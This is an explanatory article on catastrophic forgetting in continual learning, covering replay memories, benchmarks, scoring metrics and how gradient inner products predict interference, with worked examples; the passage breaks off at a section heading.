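# Gradient inner products as a measure of interference in continual learning: GEM, A-GEM and MIR

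## Forgetting, stored examples and how they are tested

Continual learning means training one model on data whose distribution changes over time, usually as a sequence of tasks. When a neural network trains on new data, its performance on earlier data tends to drop quickly and sharply, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, or just forgetting. One family of methods aims to reduce forgetting by storing a few old examples and using them while the network learns new ones. This family includes GEM (Gradient Episodic Memory), its more efficient variant A-GEM (Averaged GEM) and MIR (Maximally Interfered Retrieval). All three estimate whether a small update on a new example will harm performance on an old one. GEM and A-GEM use the inner product of two loss gradients, while MIR uses a closely related difference in loss.

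### Loss, gradient and step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which can be written together as a vector $\theta$. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) introduced GEM in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, where even their fairly small image classifier had 1,109,240 parameters.

Given an image of a handwritten digit, a classifier outputs a probability for each possible label. A loss measures how wrong this output is as a single number. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training examples small.

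The gradient $g$ is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to all the parameters. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when one parameter moves a little and the others stay put. The whole vector points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so plain gradient descent steps the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step length. Take a model with a single parameter and the loss $(\theta-3)^2$. At $\theta=1$ the loss is 4 and the gradient is $-4$. With $\eta=0.1$ the step leads to $\theta=1.4$, and the loss falls to 2.56. With $\eta=1.5$ the step leads to $\theta=7$, and the loss rises to 16. The gradient describes the loss only close to the current point, so a step that is too long can increase the loss even if its direction is right.

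In practice the algorithm computes $g$ on a small batch, often ten to a few hundred examples, and repeats the step with a new batch. Each update uses only the current batch, so it can increase the loss on earlier examples.

### A digit classifier that forgets

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Split MNIST divides it into five tasks, starting with the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) trained a network on these pairs in order, with 2,000 updates per pair and no method to reduce forgetting. When they then tested it on all ten digits, its accuracy was 19.90%.

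That is roughly the 20% a network would score by labelling every 8 and 9 correctly and every other digit wrongly. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, got 19.7% on the same sequence, and accuracy on the earlier pairs fell by 99.6 points on average. Van de Ven and Tolias's network was large enough for the task, since it reached 97.94% when trained on all the pairs together, which changed only the order of the data.

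The update rule causes this forgetting. While the network trains on 2s and 3s, no 0 or 1 contributes to the loss, so lowering the outputs for 0 and 1 on every image slightly reduces it. The parameters deeper in the network, which all the digits share, also drift. Hidekel and Raviv separated the two kinds of damage in a second experiment, training on digits 0 to 4 first and 5 to 9 afterwards. The network labelled every old digit as a new one. When it could choose only among the five old digits, its accuracy was still just 29.8%, compared with 20% for guessing.

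*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small parameter changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that they do not.

### Separate output layers and the shared classifier

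Measured forgetting depends heavily on the test conditions. The network that scored 19.90% had a shared classifier, one output layer for the classes of all tasks, and received no task label at test time. The alternative is a separate output layer for each task. The network is then told which pair an image comes from and only has to choose between, say, 0 and 1. Training on a later pair also does not change the output units of earlier pairs. Under these conditions van de Ven and Tolias's plainly trained network scored 87.19%, against 99.66% for joint training.

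An intermediate test used the same two outputs for every task. The network classified each digit as the first or second of its pair, which amounts to even or odd. It got no task label and scored 59.21%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

In *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, Farquhar and Gal (2018) consider it misleading to test a network with a separate output layer for each task. A network that labels a 1 as a 7 because 7s came later in training fails with a shared output layer, but it can pass with separate layers because 7 is not among the options. They add that anyone who knows the task at test time could train a separate classifier for each one. The objection is fair, but the easier test still has some value. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that its real challenge is to use what the tasks have in common to get better accuracy than separate networks for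 the resources used.

### Why the memory is small, and how to fill it

The obvious way to prevent forgetting is to keep all the old data and retrain on everything. Van de Ven and colleagues report that practitioners tend to do roughly this, retraining their networks from scratch at intervals despite the expense. But storing everything is not always an option. Farquhar and Gal mention a hospital that wants to delete old patient records and an advertising system whose data stream is too large to keep. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) also note in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* that if a learner may store every past example, the problem becomes ordinary training on many tasks at once.

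These arguments do not fully justify the very small memories used in the literature. Privacy is a reason to store no old examples, since, as Farquhar and Gal acknowledge, keeping even a few old records may break the law. Where privacy is not a concern, the computing time for retraining may matter more than the storage. The strict limit on memory is best understood as a convention that makes methods comparable.

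In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) stored only one to fifteen examples per class. With so few, the rule for choosing which examples to store matters, and two rules are common.

Reservoir sampling keeps a uniform random sample of everything so far. Suppose the memory has $M$ slots. The first $M$ examples fill them. When the $n$-th example arrives after that, the algorithm draws a random whole number from 1 to $n$. If the number is $M$ or less, the new example overwrites the slot with that number, and otherwise the algorithm discards it. The newcomer therefore enters with probability $M/n$. An example already in the memory loses its slot with probability $1/n$. If it was there with probability $M/(n-1)$ before, it is there afterwards with probability

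$$\frac{M}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}=\frac{M}{n},$$

the same as for the newcomer. The rule needs no knowledge of how long the stream is or where one task ends and the next begins.

It can leave classes out of the memory when slots are scarce. With 85 slots and 85 equally large classes, each class has one stored example on average, but the chance that a given class has none is about $(1-1/85)^{85}$, or 37%. About 31 classes would be missing.

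The ring buffer avoids this by keeping the last few examples of each class. With $C$ classes in total, each gets $M/C$ slots, and a new example replaces the oldest one of its own class, so every class that has appeared stays in the memory. The method requires knowing $C$ in advance, leaves the slots for future classes empty early on, and never changes the examples from a finished task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used a coarser version that keeps the last $M/T$ examples of each of $T$ tasks. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues also proposed a hybrid, which starts with reservoir sampling and switches to the ring buffer once some class is down to its last stored example.

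### Random replay

Random replay, which papers call experience replay or ER, is the simplest use of such a memory and the baseline for more elaborate methods. At each step, the algorithm combines the new batch with a second batch drawn at random from the memory and takes one ordinary gradient step. In the experiments of Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, both batches held ten examples, so the step followed the plain average of the gradients on the new and stored examples. The algorithm then applies the filling rule to the new batch. The procedure imitates joint training, using a few stored examples in place of all the old data. It does not check whether the two gradients agree. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato thought that training directly on so few examples would obviously overfit them, so the network would memorise the stored images without staying good at the old task. GEM therefore uses the stored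 examples only to check the update.

### The test beds

Most of the evidence on GEM, A-GEM and random replay comes from four benchmarks, each made by splitting or transforming an ordinary image dataset.

| Benchmark | What changes from task to task | Typical size | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | A fixed random shuffle of the pixels, different for each task | 20 tasks, 1,000 images each, 10 digits | Same ten outputs for all tasks |
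| Rotated MNIST | A fixed rotation between 0 and 180 degrees | 20 tasks, 1,000 images each, 10 digits | Same ten outputs for all tasks |
| Split CIFAR | New classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs | 20 tasks, 2,500 images each, 5 classes | Usually one layer per task |
| Split miniImageNet | New classes from a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs | 20 tasks, 5 classes each, 600 images per class | Usually one layer per task |

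These benchmarks differ in how closely their tasks are related. In Rotated MNIST, neighbouring angles are nearly the same task, so learning one can help with another, but tasks at very different angles can conflict (an upside-down 2 may look like a 5). In Permuted MNIST, the inputs of different tasks are unrelated. Farquhar and Gal consider this an unrealistic best case because a newly shuffled image resembles nothing the network has seen, so the network is uncertain about it. In real settings, they argue, new inputs look confusingly like old ones and the network makes confident mistakes on them. They also note that virtually every proposed method does well on Permuted MNIST. *Information-Theoretic Dual Memory System for Continual Learning* (2025) still uses both MNIST variants, with 20 tasks each.

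The sizes in the table vary between papers. Van de Ven and Tolias used ten permutations with all 60,000 training images, and Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues used 23 permutations. Scores on "Permuted MNIST" from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

Most work on GEM and related methods also allows only one pass through the training data. Each example arrives once, in a small batch, and is seen again only if it is stored in memory. This complicates tuning the learning rate and other settings, because trying several values requires several passes. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues therefore set aside three tasks for tuning, with any number of passes allowed, and measured performance on the other 17 in one pass.

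### Scoring a learner

After each task, the experimenter tests the network on all the tasks. Write $R_{i,j}$ for the test accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. With $T$ tasks, average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

$$\mathrm{ACC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}R_{T,j}$$

Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined, compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy right after training on it:

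$$\mathrm{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\right)$$

The forgetting measure comes from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. It starts from the best accuracy the network ever had on the task before the final one:

$$F=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l\in\{1,\dots,T-1\}}R_{l,j}-R_{T,j}\right)$$

Here is an invented run with three tasks.

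| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After task 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| After task 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Average accuracy is $(0.70+0.60+0.95)/3=0.75$. Backward transfer is $\left((0.70-0.80)+(0.60-0.90)\right)/2=-0.20$. The forgetting measure $F$ is $\left((0.85-0.70)+(0.90-0.60)\right)/2=0.225$. Heavy forgetting makes backward transfer very negative and $F$ large and positive. Their sizes differ here because training on task 2 raised accuracy on task 1 from 0.80 to 0.85, and training on task 3 then lowered it to 0.70. Backward transfer uses the drop from 0.80, while $F$ uses the drop from the peak of 0.85.

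Average accuracy alone does not show how performance differs between tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a model with 0% accuracy on task one and 100% on task two, which has the same average as a model with the reverse. Measuring forgetting alone is also inadequate, because a network that never learns anything shows no forgetting.

Backward transfer figures from different papers may not be comparable either, because papers can use different formulas and different numbers of training passes. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2022) averages over every later test of every earlier task, not just the final row. On the run above, this gives $(0.05-0.10-0.30)/3$, about $-0.12$ instead of $-0.20$. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained one network on Rotated MNIST with no protection against forgetting, backward transfer was $-0.08$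 with one pass over each task and $-0.40$ with five. The single-pass protocol produces less forgetting than longer training would.

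## What the inner product of two gradients measures

We can check whether a training step harms an old example by taking the step and recomputing the example's loss. We can also estimate the change in its loss before taking the step, using only the gradients of the new and old examples and the learning rate.

### The loss change after one small step

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on a new example, and let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradient of the loss $\ell_{\text{old}}$ on an old one, both at the current parameters $\theta$. Plain gradient descent on the new example moves parameter number $j$ by $-\eta g_j$. The old loss changes at the rate $g_{\text{old},j}$ as that parameter moves, so this one parameter contributes about $-\eta\,g_j\,g_{\text{old},j}$. Adding up the contributions of all parameters gives

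$$\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta-\eta g)-\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)=-\eta\; g\cdot g_{\text{old}}+O(\eta^2),\qquad g\cdot g_{\text{old}}=\sum_j g_j\,g_{\text{old},j}$$

The sum $g\cdot g_{\text{old}}$ is the gradient inner product, or dot product. The $O(\eta^2)$ terms shrink at least as fast as $\eta^2$ and come from curvature, the change in the gradient along the step. Halving the learning rate halves the inner-product term and cuts the rest to about a quarter. So unless the inner product is zero, its sign determines whether the old loss rises or falls once the step is short enough.

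For the new example itself, the change in loss is $-\eta\,g\cdot g$. This is never positive, because $g\cdot g$ is a sum of squares, so a short step lowers the loss it trains on. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, used both results to study how networks generalise to unseen images, measuring whether a small step that lowers the loss on one image also lowers it on another.

The formula also covers steps that do not follow the new example's gradient. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* that, for any update direction $u$, the step $\theta-\eta u$ changes the old loss by $-\eta\,g_{\text{old}}\cdot u$ to first order. An algorithm can therefore take the old examples into account when choosing $u$.

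Two parameters are enough to see this at work. Suppose the new example has the gradient $g=(1,0)$, two old examples have the gradients $g_1=(-1,2)$ and $g_2=(1,0)$, and the learning rate is $\eta=0.1$. The inner products are

$$g\cdot g_1=1\cdot(-1)+0\cdot 2=-1,\qquad g\cdot g_2=1\cdot 1+0\cdot 0=1$$

The plain step therefore raises the first old loss by $0.1$ and lowers the second old loss and the new loss by $0.1$ each. The large second entry of $g_1$ has no effect, because the plain step does not move the second parameter.

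The harm to the first old example is avoidable here. The update $u=(1,1)$ has an inner product of 1 with each of the three gradients, so it lowers each loss by $0.1$. But the step is longer, which makes the neglected curvature terms larger.

### Transfer and interference

*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases et al., 2018) defines transfer between two examples as a positive inner product of their loss gradients, so that learning one improves performance on the other without further training on it. It defines interference as a negative inner product, where learning one example means unlearning the other.

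Both definitions are symmetric, because $g\cdot g_{\text{old}}=g_{\text{old}}\cdot g$. In the example with two parameters, a plain step on the new example raises the first old loss by $0.1$, and a plain step on that old example would raise the new loss by the same amount. But the step on the new example lowers its own loss by $0.1$, while the step on the old one would lower its own loss by $0.1\times 5=0.5$, since $g_1\cdot g_1=5$.

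Interference between two examples is symmetric only when both gradients are taken at the same parameters. In continual learning, the network trains on the examples at different times, and the parameters and both gradients change in between. Symmetric interference at one moment therefore does not imply that learning the examples in either order leads to the same result.

An inner product of zero means there is neither transfer nor interference. This happens, for example, when the two examples depend on entirely different parameters, so that every term in the sum has a zero factor. Riemer and colleagues point out that methods that reduce forgetting by keeping tasks on separate parameters therefore remove the opportunity for transfer as well as for interference. Because a network still has unknown data to learn, they also want its gradients to align with those of future examples, not just past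 ones, and they designed the training method MER (Meta-Experience Replay) to encourage this.

### Direction and size

The inner product combines the sizes of two gradients with the angle between them:

$$g\cdot g_{\text{old}}=\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{old}}\rVert\cos(g,g_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\lVert g\rVert$ is the length of the gradient, the square root of $g\cdot g$. The cosine is $-1$ when the gradients point in opposite directions, 0 when they are perpendicular, and 1 when they point in the same direction. For the old gradients above, the cosine with $g$ is $-1/\sqrt5$, about $-0.45$, for $g_1$ and exactly 1 for $g_2$. The two predicted loss changes are equal in size because $g_1$ is longer. If $g_1$ were a hundred times longer, its cosine would stay at $-0.45$, but the predicted harm would be a hundred times greater.

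The inner product is the right quantity for predicting how much a loss will change, because the cosine describes only whether the gradients of two examples point in compatible directions. The cosine is useful for comparing networks or stages of training whose gradients differ in scale. Fort and colleagues used both the average sign of the inner product and the average cosine. They found the sign clearer for pairs of images from different classes and the cosine more useful within a class.

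The cosine ignores the size of the gradients, which can be useful information. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, searched for mislabelled training examples by comparing each example's gradient with the gradients of a few examples known to be correct. Mislabelled examples tended to have larger gradients than normal ones. On one of their language datasets, the cosine did worse than the plain inner product once they inspected 15% or more of the data (comparing class by class in both cases). But when sizes are kept, a few correct examples with very large gradients can dominate the score. Nguyen and colleagues suggest normalising only the gradients of the correct examples, but they did not test this.

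The cosine is also unreliable when one gradient is close to zero. Changing a gradient from $(0.001,0)$ to $(-0.001,0)$ flips its cosine with $(1,0)$ from 1 to $-1$, while the inner product changes by only 0.002. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) reports this effect in simulated resistor networks that learn by gradient descent. A network was trained on task A and then on a second task whose similarity to A could be varied. When the second task was identical to A, the gradients aligned and there was no forgetting. When it required opposite outputs for the same inputs, the gradients pointed in opposite directions and forgetting was largest. Between these extremes the cosine varied much more from one checkpoint to the next, partly because one of the gradients could be very small. The paper concludes that gradient overlap is a local diagnostic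 of conflict and not a complete theory of forgetting.

Old examples often have small gradients because the network has usually learned them well. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, give the case of a squared-error loss, whose gradient is the gradient of the network's output multiplied by the remaining error. If the error is zero, the loss gradient and its inner product with every other gradient are also zero. The zero inner product correctly indicates that a very short step will barely change the old loss, but a longer step can still increase that loss through curvature.

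### Output errors and features

The formula so far does not explain why two examples should conflict. The last layer of a classifier gives a clear answer.

The output layer multiplies a feature vector $\phi$, the activity of the layer below it, by a weight matrix $W$ with one row per class. This gives a vector of class scores $z=W\phi$, which softmax turns into probabilities, $p_c=e^{z_c}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $z_c$ is $p_c-1$ if $c$ is the correct class and $p_c$ otherwise. These derivatives form a vector $r$, the output error, which equals the predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere.

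The weight in row $c$ and column $d$ influences only the score of class $c$, and does so in proportion to the feature $\phi_d$. Its derivative is therefore $r_c\phi_d$. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on detecting when the data given to a model for tables have shifted, sets out this derivation step by step. For two examples with output errors $r$ and $r'$ and features $\phi$ and $\phi'$, the inner product of the last-layer gradients splits into two factors:

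$$\sum_{c,d} r_c\phi_d\,r'_c\phi'_d=(r\cdot r')\,(\phi\cdot\phi')$$

The first factor compares the errors and the second compares the features.

If two examples in a two-class problem have the same feature vector of length 1, their feature product is 1 and the network gives both the same prediction, say a probability of 0.6 for class one and 0.4 for class two. An example of class one then has the output error $(0.6-1,\;0.4)=(-0.4,\,0.4)$, and an example of class two has $(0.6,\;0.4-1)=(0.6,\,-0.6)$.

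| Labels of the two examples | Product of output errors | Inner product | Predicted loss change at $\eta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both class one | $0.16+0.16$ | $+0.32$ | $-0.032$ |
| Class one and class two | $-0.24-0.24$ | $-0.48$ | $+0.048$ |

The first-order estimate is easy to check exactly here. A step of 0.1 on an example of class one raises that class's score by 0.04 and lowers class two's by 0.04, which increases the probability of class one from 0.600 to about 0.619. The loss on the other example falls by 0.031 if its label is class one and rises by 0.049 if its label is class two, so the estimate is off by about 0.001 in each case.

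If the feature vectors of the two examples are orthogonal, the feature product is 0, and so is the last layer's contribution to the inner product, whatever the labels. Interference is therefore strongest for inputs with similar features but different labels. For two inputs with identical features and different labels, the inner product is $-2p(1-p)\lVert\phi\rVert^2$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the old label. For features of length 1, it is $-0.18$ at $p=0.9$ and $-0.5$ at $p=0.5$. So interference with a firmly learned old example is mild at first and becomes stronger as the network starts to forget it.

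Nguyen and colleagues show that two examples of the same class always have a positive error product. Both errors are negative at the correct class and positive everywhere else, so every term in the product is positive. For examples of different classes, the product is always negative if there are only two classes, but it can be positive if there are more. For example, if the network confidently mistakes both a cat and a dog for a horse, correcting either mistake means lowering the horse score, which helps to correct the other.

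The features can also reverse these signs, but only if the units can output negative numbers. In that case, features that point in opposite directions turn interference between two labels into transfer. Many networks use units that output only zero or positive numbers, so their feature products are never negative.

Nguyen and colleagues also worked out what happens as training makes the network more confident. They assume $d$ classes, a probability $\alpha$ for the correct class and an equal split of the remainder. The error product is then

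$$(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{d}{d-1}\ \text{for the same class},\qquad -(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{d}{(d-1)^2}\ \text{for different classes}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha=0.9$, the inner product is about $+0.011$ for examples of the same class and $-0.0012$ for examples of different classes. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that examples from different classes become nearly independent while the same-class product remains large. The second claim is too strong, because by their own formula both products shrink with the square of $1-\alpha$, and the same-class product stays $d-1$ times larger in magnitude.

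Their measurements broadly agree with this account. They computed gradient inner products for pairs of correctly labelled film reviews, using a language model that classified reviews as positive or negative. Pairs from the same class almost always had positive products. Pairs from different classes had products sharply concentrated around zero, with positive and negative values about equally likely. In a small classifier with three classes, mislabelled points had large gradients opposite to those of correct points from their true class. This supports the claim that similar inputs with conflicting labels interfere most, since a mislabelled point is an extreme case of such a conflict.

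The factorisation also helps to explain how interference differs between benchmarks. Rotated MNIST can give similar inputs different labels, as with the upside-down 2, while Permuted MNIST's inputs are unrelated across tasks, which keeps their overlap small. When each task has its own output layer, these layers contribute exactly zero to the inner product between tasks, so all interference comes from the layers below.

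### All layers at once

The same reasoning extends to the whole network. Changing a parameter changes the loss only by changing the output scores, so every loss gradient combines the output error with the derivatives of the scores. The inner product over all parameters becomes

$$g\cdot g'=r^{\top}\,\Theta(x,x')\,r',\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\sum_j \frac{\partial z(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\left(\frac{\partial z(x')}{\partial\theta_j}\right)^{\!\top}$$

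The matrix $\Theta(x,x')$ is the neural tangent kernel, which *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) introduced. It has one row and one column per class. Its entry for classes $a$ and $b$ measures how much a small gradient step that raises score $b$ on input $x'$ also raises score $a$ on input $x$. The kernel does not depend on the labels, which affect the inner product only through the errors $r$ and $r'$. These errors determine whether the shared change in scores helps or hurts. If only the last layer could change, the kernel would have the feature product $\phi\cdot\phi'$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives back the earlier formula.

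In the limit of infinitely wide layers, the kernel takes a fixed value at the start of training and keeps it. In a real network it changes as the parameters change, so an inner product describes the two examples only at the point in training when it is computed.

Doan and colleagues analysed forgetting under the assumption of a fixed kernel. They measured forgetting as the squared change in the network's outputs on old inputs, and found that greater overlap between two tasks raises the risk of forgetting. This is compatible with related tasks helping each other, because their measure counts any change in the outputs, including an improvement. Forgetting in their formula also depends on how much of the new task the network still has to learn. If the old network already solves the new task perfectly, the errors are zero and nothing changes, however large the overlap. Otherwise, high overlap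 means that learning one task will change the outputs on the other, and whether that change is harmful depends on the errors.

The kernel is a sum over parameters, so each layer makes its own contribution. *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks* (Bindra and Panwar, 2026) derives these contributions for linear networks. Each is the overlap between the activities that the two inputs produce at the layer's input, multiplied by a matrix that depends on the layers above. To first order, an update to a single layer therefore does not change the output for an old input if the old and new inputs produce activities that do not overlap at that layer's input. The same kernel governs how fast the network learns the new item, how much performance on related items improves and how much performance on old items declines.

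They then tested whether kernels could forecast damage in ordinary nonlinear networks. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kernels computed before the new learning correlated at 0.79 with the interference at each stage of the network. In a larger residual network, they correlated at 0.94 with the change in predictions for old classes. The forecasts also identified the best stage to train in 52 of 60 conditions in which the new item had a familiar kind of output.

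Different layers can contribute to the inner product with opposite signs, which may explain why two analyses apparently disagree. Nguyen and colleagues, who analysed the last layer, argue that examples from different classes become increasingly independent. Fort and colleagues used all the parameters and found that agreement between classes increased during training, then fell back towards zero once the network began to overfit. Early layers detect edges and other features that many classes share, so improving them for one class can help another even while the last layer has to tell the two apart. On CIFAR-100, Fort and colleagues also found more agreement between classes in the same broader group than between unrelated classes, although they had not trained the network on those groups.

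### What an average hides

Methods rarely compare a new gradient with every stored gradient. They usually average the stored ones first. Because the inner product is a sum, averaging before or after makes no difference to the result:

$$g\cdot\left(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}g_k\right)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}g\cdot g_k$$

The left side needs one inner product and the right side needs $n$. That one number correctly predicts the change in the average old loss but contains no information about how the change is spread over the examples.

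For example, the two old gradients from the start of this section have the average $\left((-1,2)+(1,0)\right)/2=(0,1)$, whose inner product with $g=(1,0)$ is 0. The average old loss therefore stays the same to first order, but the plain step raises one old loss by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1.

The imbalance can be much greater. Suppose memory holds 100 examples, of which 99 have an inner product of $+0.1$ with the new gradient and one has an inner product of $-5$. The average is $(9.9-5)/100=0.049$, which indicates mild transfer. At a learning rate of 0.1, the average loss falls by about 0.005, but the loss on the example with the negative inner product rises by 0.5.

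Singh and colleagues define a measure of risk that avoids this. For a set of stored gradients, it is the largest conflict that any single one of them has with the update $u$:

$$\mathcal R(u)=\max_k\,\max\left(0,\,-g_k\cdot u\right)$$

In the example with two old gradients the risk is 1, and in the example with a hundred it is 5. A worst-case measure may be determined by a single example that is mislabelled or very unusual, and a method that always avoids the strongest conflict may then learn less than it should. Averaging reduces the influence of such examples, but also that of legitimate ones.

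The inner product also sums the contributions of all parameters, so positive and negative terms can cancel without showing in the total. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) separates these terms in language models, comparing the gradient of questions a model could already answer with the gradient of questions it was to be taught. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a broad test of general knowledge, 47.7% of the parameters had positive terms, which summed to $+692$, and the other 52.3% had negative terms, which summed to $-1851$. The total of $-1159$ indicates interference, even though nearly half of the parameters were moving in a helpful direction.

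### Gradient agreement in trained networks

Riemer and colleagues measured interference in a network trained with random replay. For each new example, they computed its gradient and the gradients of five examples drawn at random from everything the network had seen so far, including examples no longer in memory. The inner product between new and old gradients averaged $-0.57$ on Permuted MNIST, $-1.65$ on Rotated MNIST, and $-1.28$ on a harder version of Permuted MNIST with 100 tasks of 200 images each. New examples thus conflicted with old ones on average, despite the replay.

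The stronger interference on Rotated MNIST fits the explanation that tasks interfere when similar inputs have different labels. But the inner product depends on the gradients' sizes as well as the angle between them, so larger gradients alone could produce such a difference. For example, the tasks in the two versions of Permuted MNIST are equally unrelated, yet their average inner products differ by more than a factor of two, perhaps because a network that sees only 200 images per task still makes larger errors and so has larger gradients.

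Yang and colleagues tested whether the inner product identifies which old examples a model will forget. They used five language models with one to seven billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions. They treated the questions a model answered correctly at the start as its old knowledge and trained it on the questions it got wrong. Among the old questions with negative inner products, they compared the one-third with the strongest interference to the one-third with the weakest.

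| Model and question set | Forgotten, weakest interference | Forgotten, strongest interference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 0.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, science (ARC-C) | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, science (ARC-C) | 6.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medicine (MedQA) | 11.1% | 12.6% |

In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the group with the strongest interference lost more questions than the group with the weakest, which lost none in nine of them. This is good evidence that the size of a negative inner product helps predict the risk of forgetting. It is weaker evidence about the sign, since the comparison leaves out old questions with positive inner products. The table also shows that the measure is far from determining which questions are lost. The 7-billion-parameter model retained about 95% of the science questions with the strongest interference,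 and in one combination the two groups hardly differed.

One inner product describes one step, whereas training on a task takes thousands. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, added up the inner products along the whole path. At every step they multiplied the learning rate by the inner product of the old task's gradient and the current task's gradient, and they summed the results over all later tasks. Call this sum $\mathcal G$. They proved that, with a constant learning rate $c$, the expected rise in an old task's training loss is at most

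$$-\mathcal G+\frac{\beta c^2L^2}{2}\,N\,(T-i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps per task and $T-i$ is the number of tasks after the old one. The constant $L$ limits how steep the loss can be, and $\beta$ limits how quickly its gradient can change. The first part adds up the single-step formula over training. The second part accounts for curvature and grows with every further step.

They then trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes, and compared $-\mathcal G$ with the actual change in the old losses. When the learning rate kept shrinking across all the tasks, the two were fairly close and fluctuated similarly. When it shrank within each task but was reset at the start of the next, a visible gap remained. With a constant learning rate, $\mathcal G$ was large and positive, particularly for the earliest tasks. This does not guarantee that the old losses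 did not rise, even though it would indicate a lot of transfer on its own, because the curvature part of the bound is also largest there.

Conflict between tasks can persist even when a method restricts how far the parameters move. Peire, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Affect and Effect*, trained a network to recognise emotions from recordings of electrical brain activity, treating each new person as a new task. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients for successive people. Interference remained when they added elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. The penalty limited the size of the updates, but the gradients for two people could still point in opposite directions.

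## When the sign gives the wrong answer

A positive inner product means that a short enough step on a new example lowers the loss on an old one. In real training, the sign can be misleading for any of four reasons: the step has a fixed length, thousands of other steps follow it, the optimiser usually changes the gradient before applying it, and the old gradient comes from a few stored examples instead of all the old data. Recomputing the old loss after a trial step, as MIR does, catches only some of these failures.

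### Curvature

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and the loss on an old example is $5\theta^2$. At $\theta=0.01$ this loss is 0.0005 and its gradient is $10\theta=0.1$. A new example has a gradient of 1, so the inner product is $+0.1$. With $\eta=0.1$, the first-order formula predicts that the old loss will fall by 0.01, which is impossible because the loss is only 0.0005 and cannot go below zero. A gradient step on the new example moves the parameter from 0.01 to $-0.09$, which raises the old loss by 0.04 to 0.0405.

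The second-order term explains the difference:

$$\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta-\eta g)-\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)\approx-\eta\,g\cdot g_{\text{old}}+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}H\,g$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. In the example it is just the number 10, so the second term is $0.01/2\times 10=0.05$, and $-0.01+0.05=0.04$. If both the inner product and $g^{\top}Hg$ are positive, the old loss falls only when

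$$\eta<\frac{2\,g\cdot g_{\text{old}}}{g^{\top}H\,g},$$

which is 0.02 here. At $\eta=0.01$ the step would have landed exactly on the minimum.

The sign is most likely to be wrong for well-learned old examples, because their gradients are small. How serious the problem is depends on the loss. For a single example, the sign is always right in a two-class classifier with cross-entropy loss and scores that are linear in the parameters, because any step that raises the correct class's lead lowers the loss, however long the step is. This guarantee doesn't hold for a deep network, whose scores are nonlinear in the parameters, or for an average over several stored examples, whose gradients can cancel while their curvatures add up.

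Recomputing the loss after a trial step as long as the real one catches this failure for every example checked, since the new loss already includes the effect of curvature. The remedy is then to shorten the step or change its direction.

### Many small steps

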